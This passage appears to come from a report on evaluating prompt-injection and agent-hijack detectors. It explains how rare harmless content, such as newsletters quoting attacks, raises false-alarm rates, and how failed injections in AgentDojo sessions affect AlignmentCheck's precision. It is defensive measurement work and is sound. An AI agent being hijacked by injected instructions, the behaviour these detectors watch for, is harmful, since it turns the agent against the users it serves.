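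A rare type of harmless case can push a detector over its false-alarm limit by itself. Suppose 0.5% of an organisation's e-mails are security newsletters that quote attacks, and the detector flags a fifth of them. These newsletters alone produce a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, above the 0.09% limit. A team should therefore measure the false-alarm rate separately for each important type of harmless case, then weight the results by how common each type is in its own traffic.

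The team also has to decide how to count attacks that fail. A session in which the agent ignored an injection is a positive case for a detector of injections but a harmless case for a detector of hijacks. AgentDojo has 4,987 such sessions, more than twice the number of hijacked ones. AlignmentCheck flagged 21% of them with Llama and 6% with Claude. Counting these alerts as false lowers AlignmentCheck's precision, although a security team might well want to know about a failed attack.
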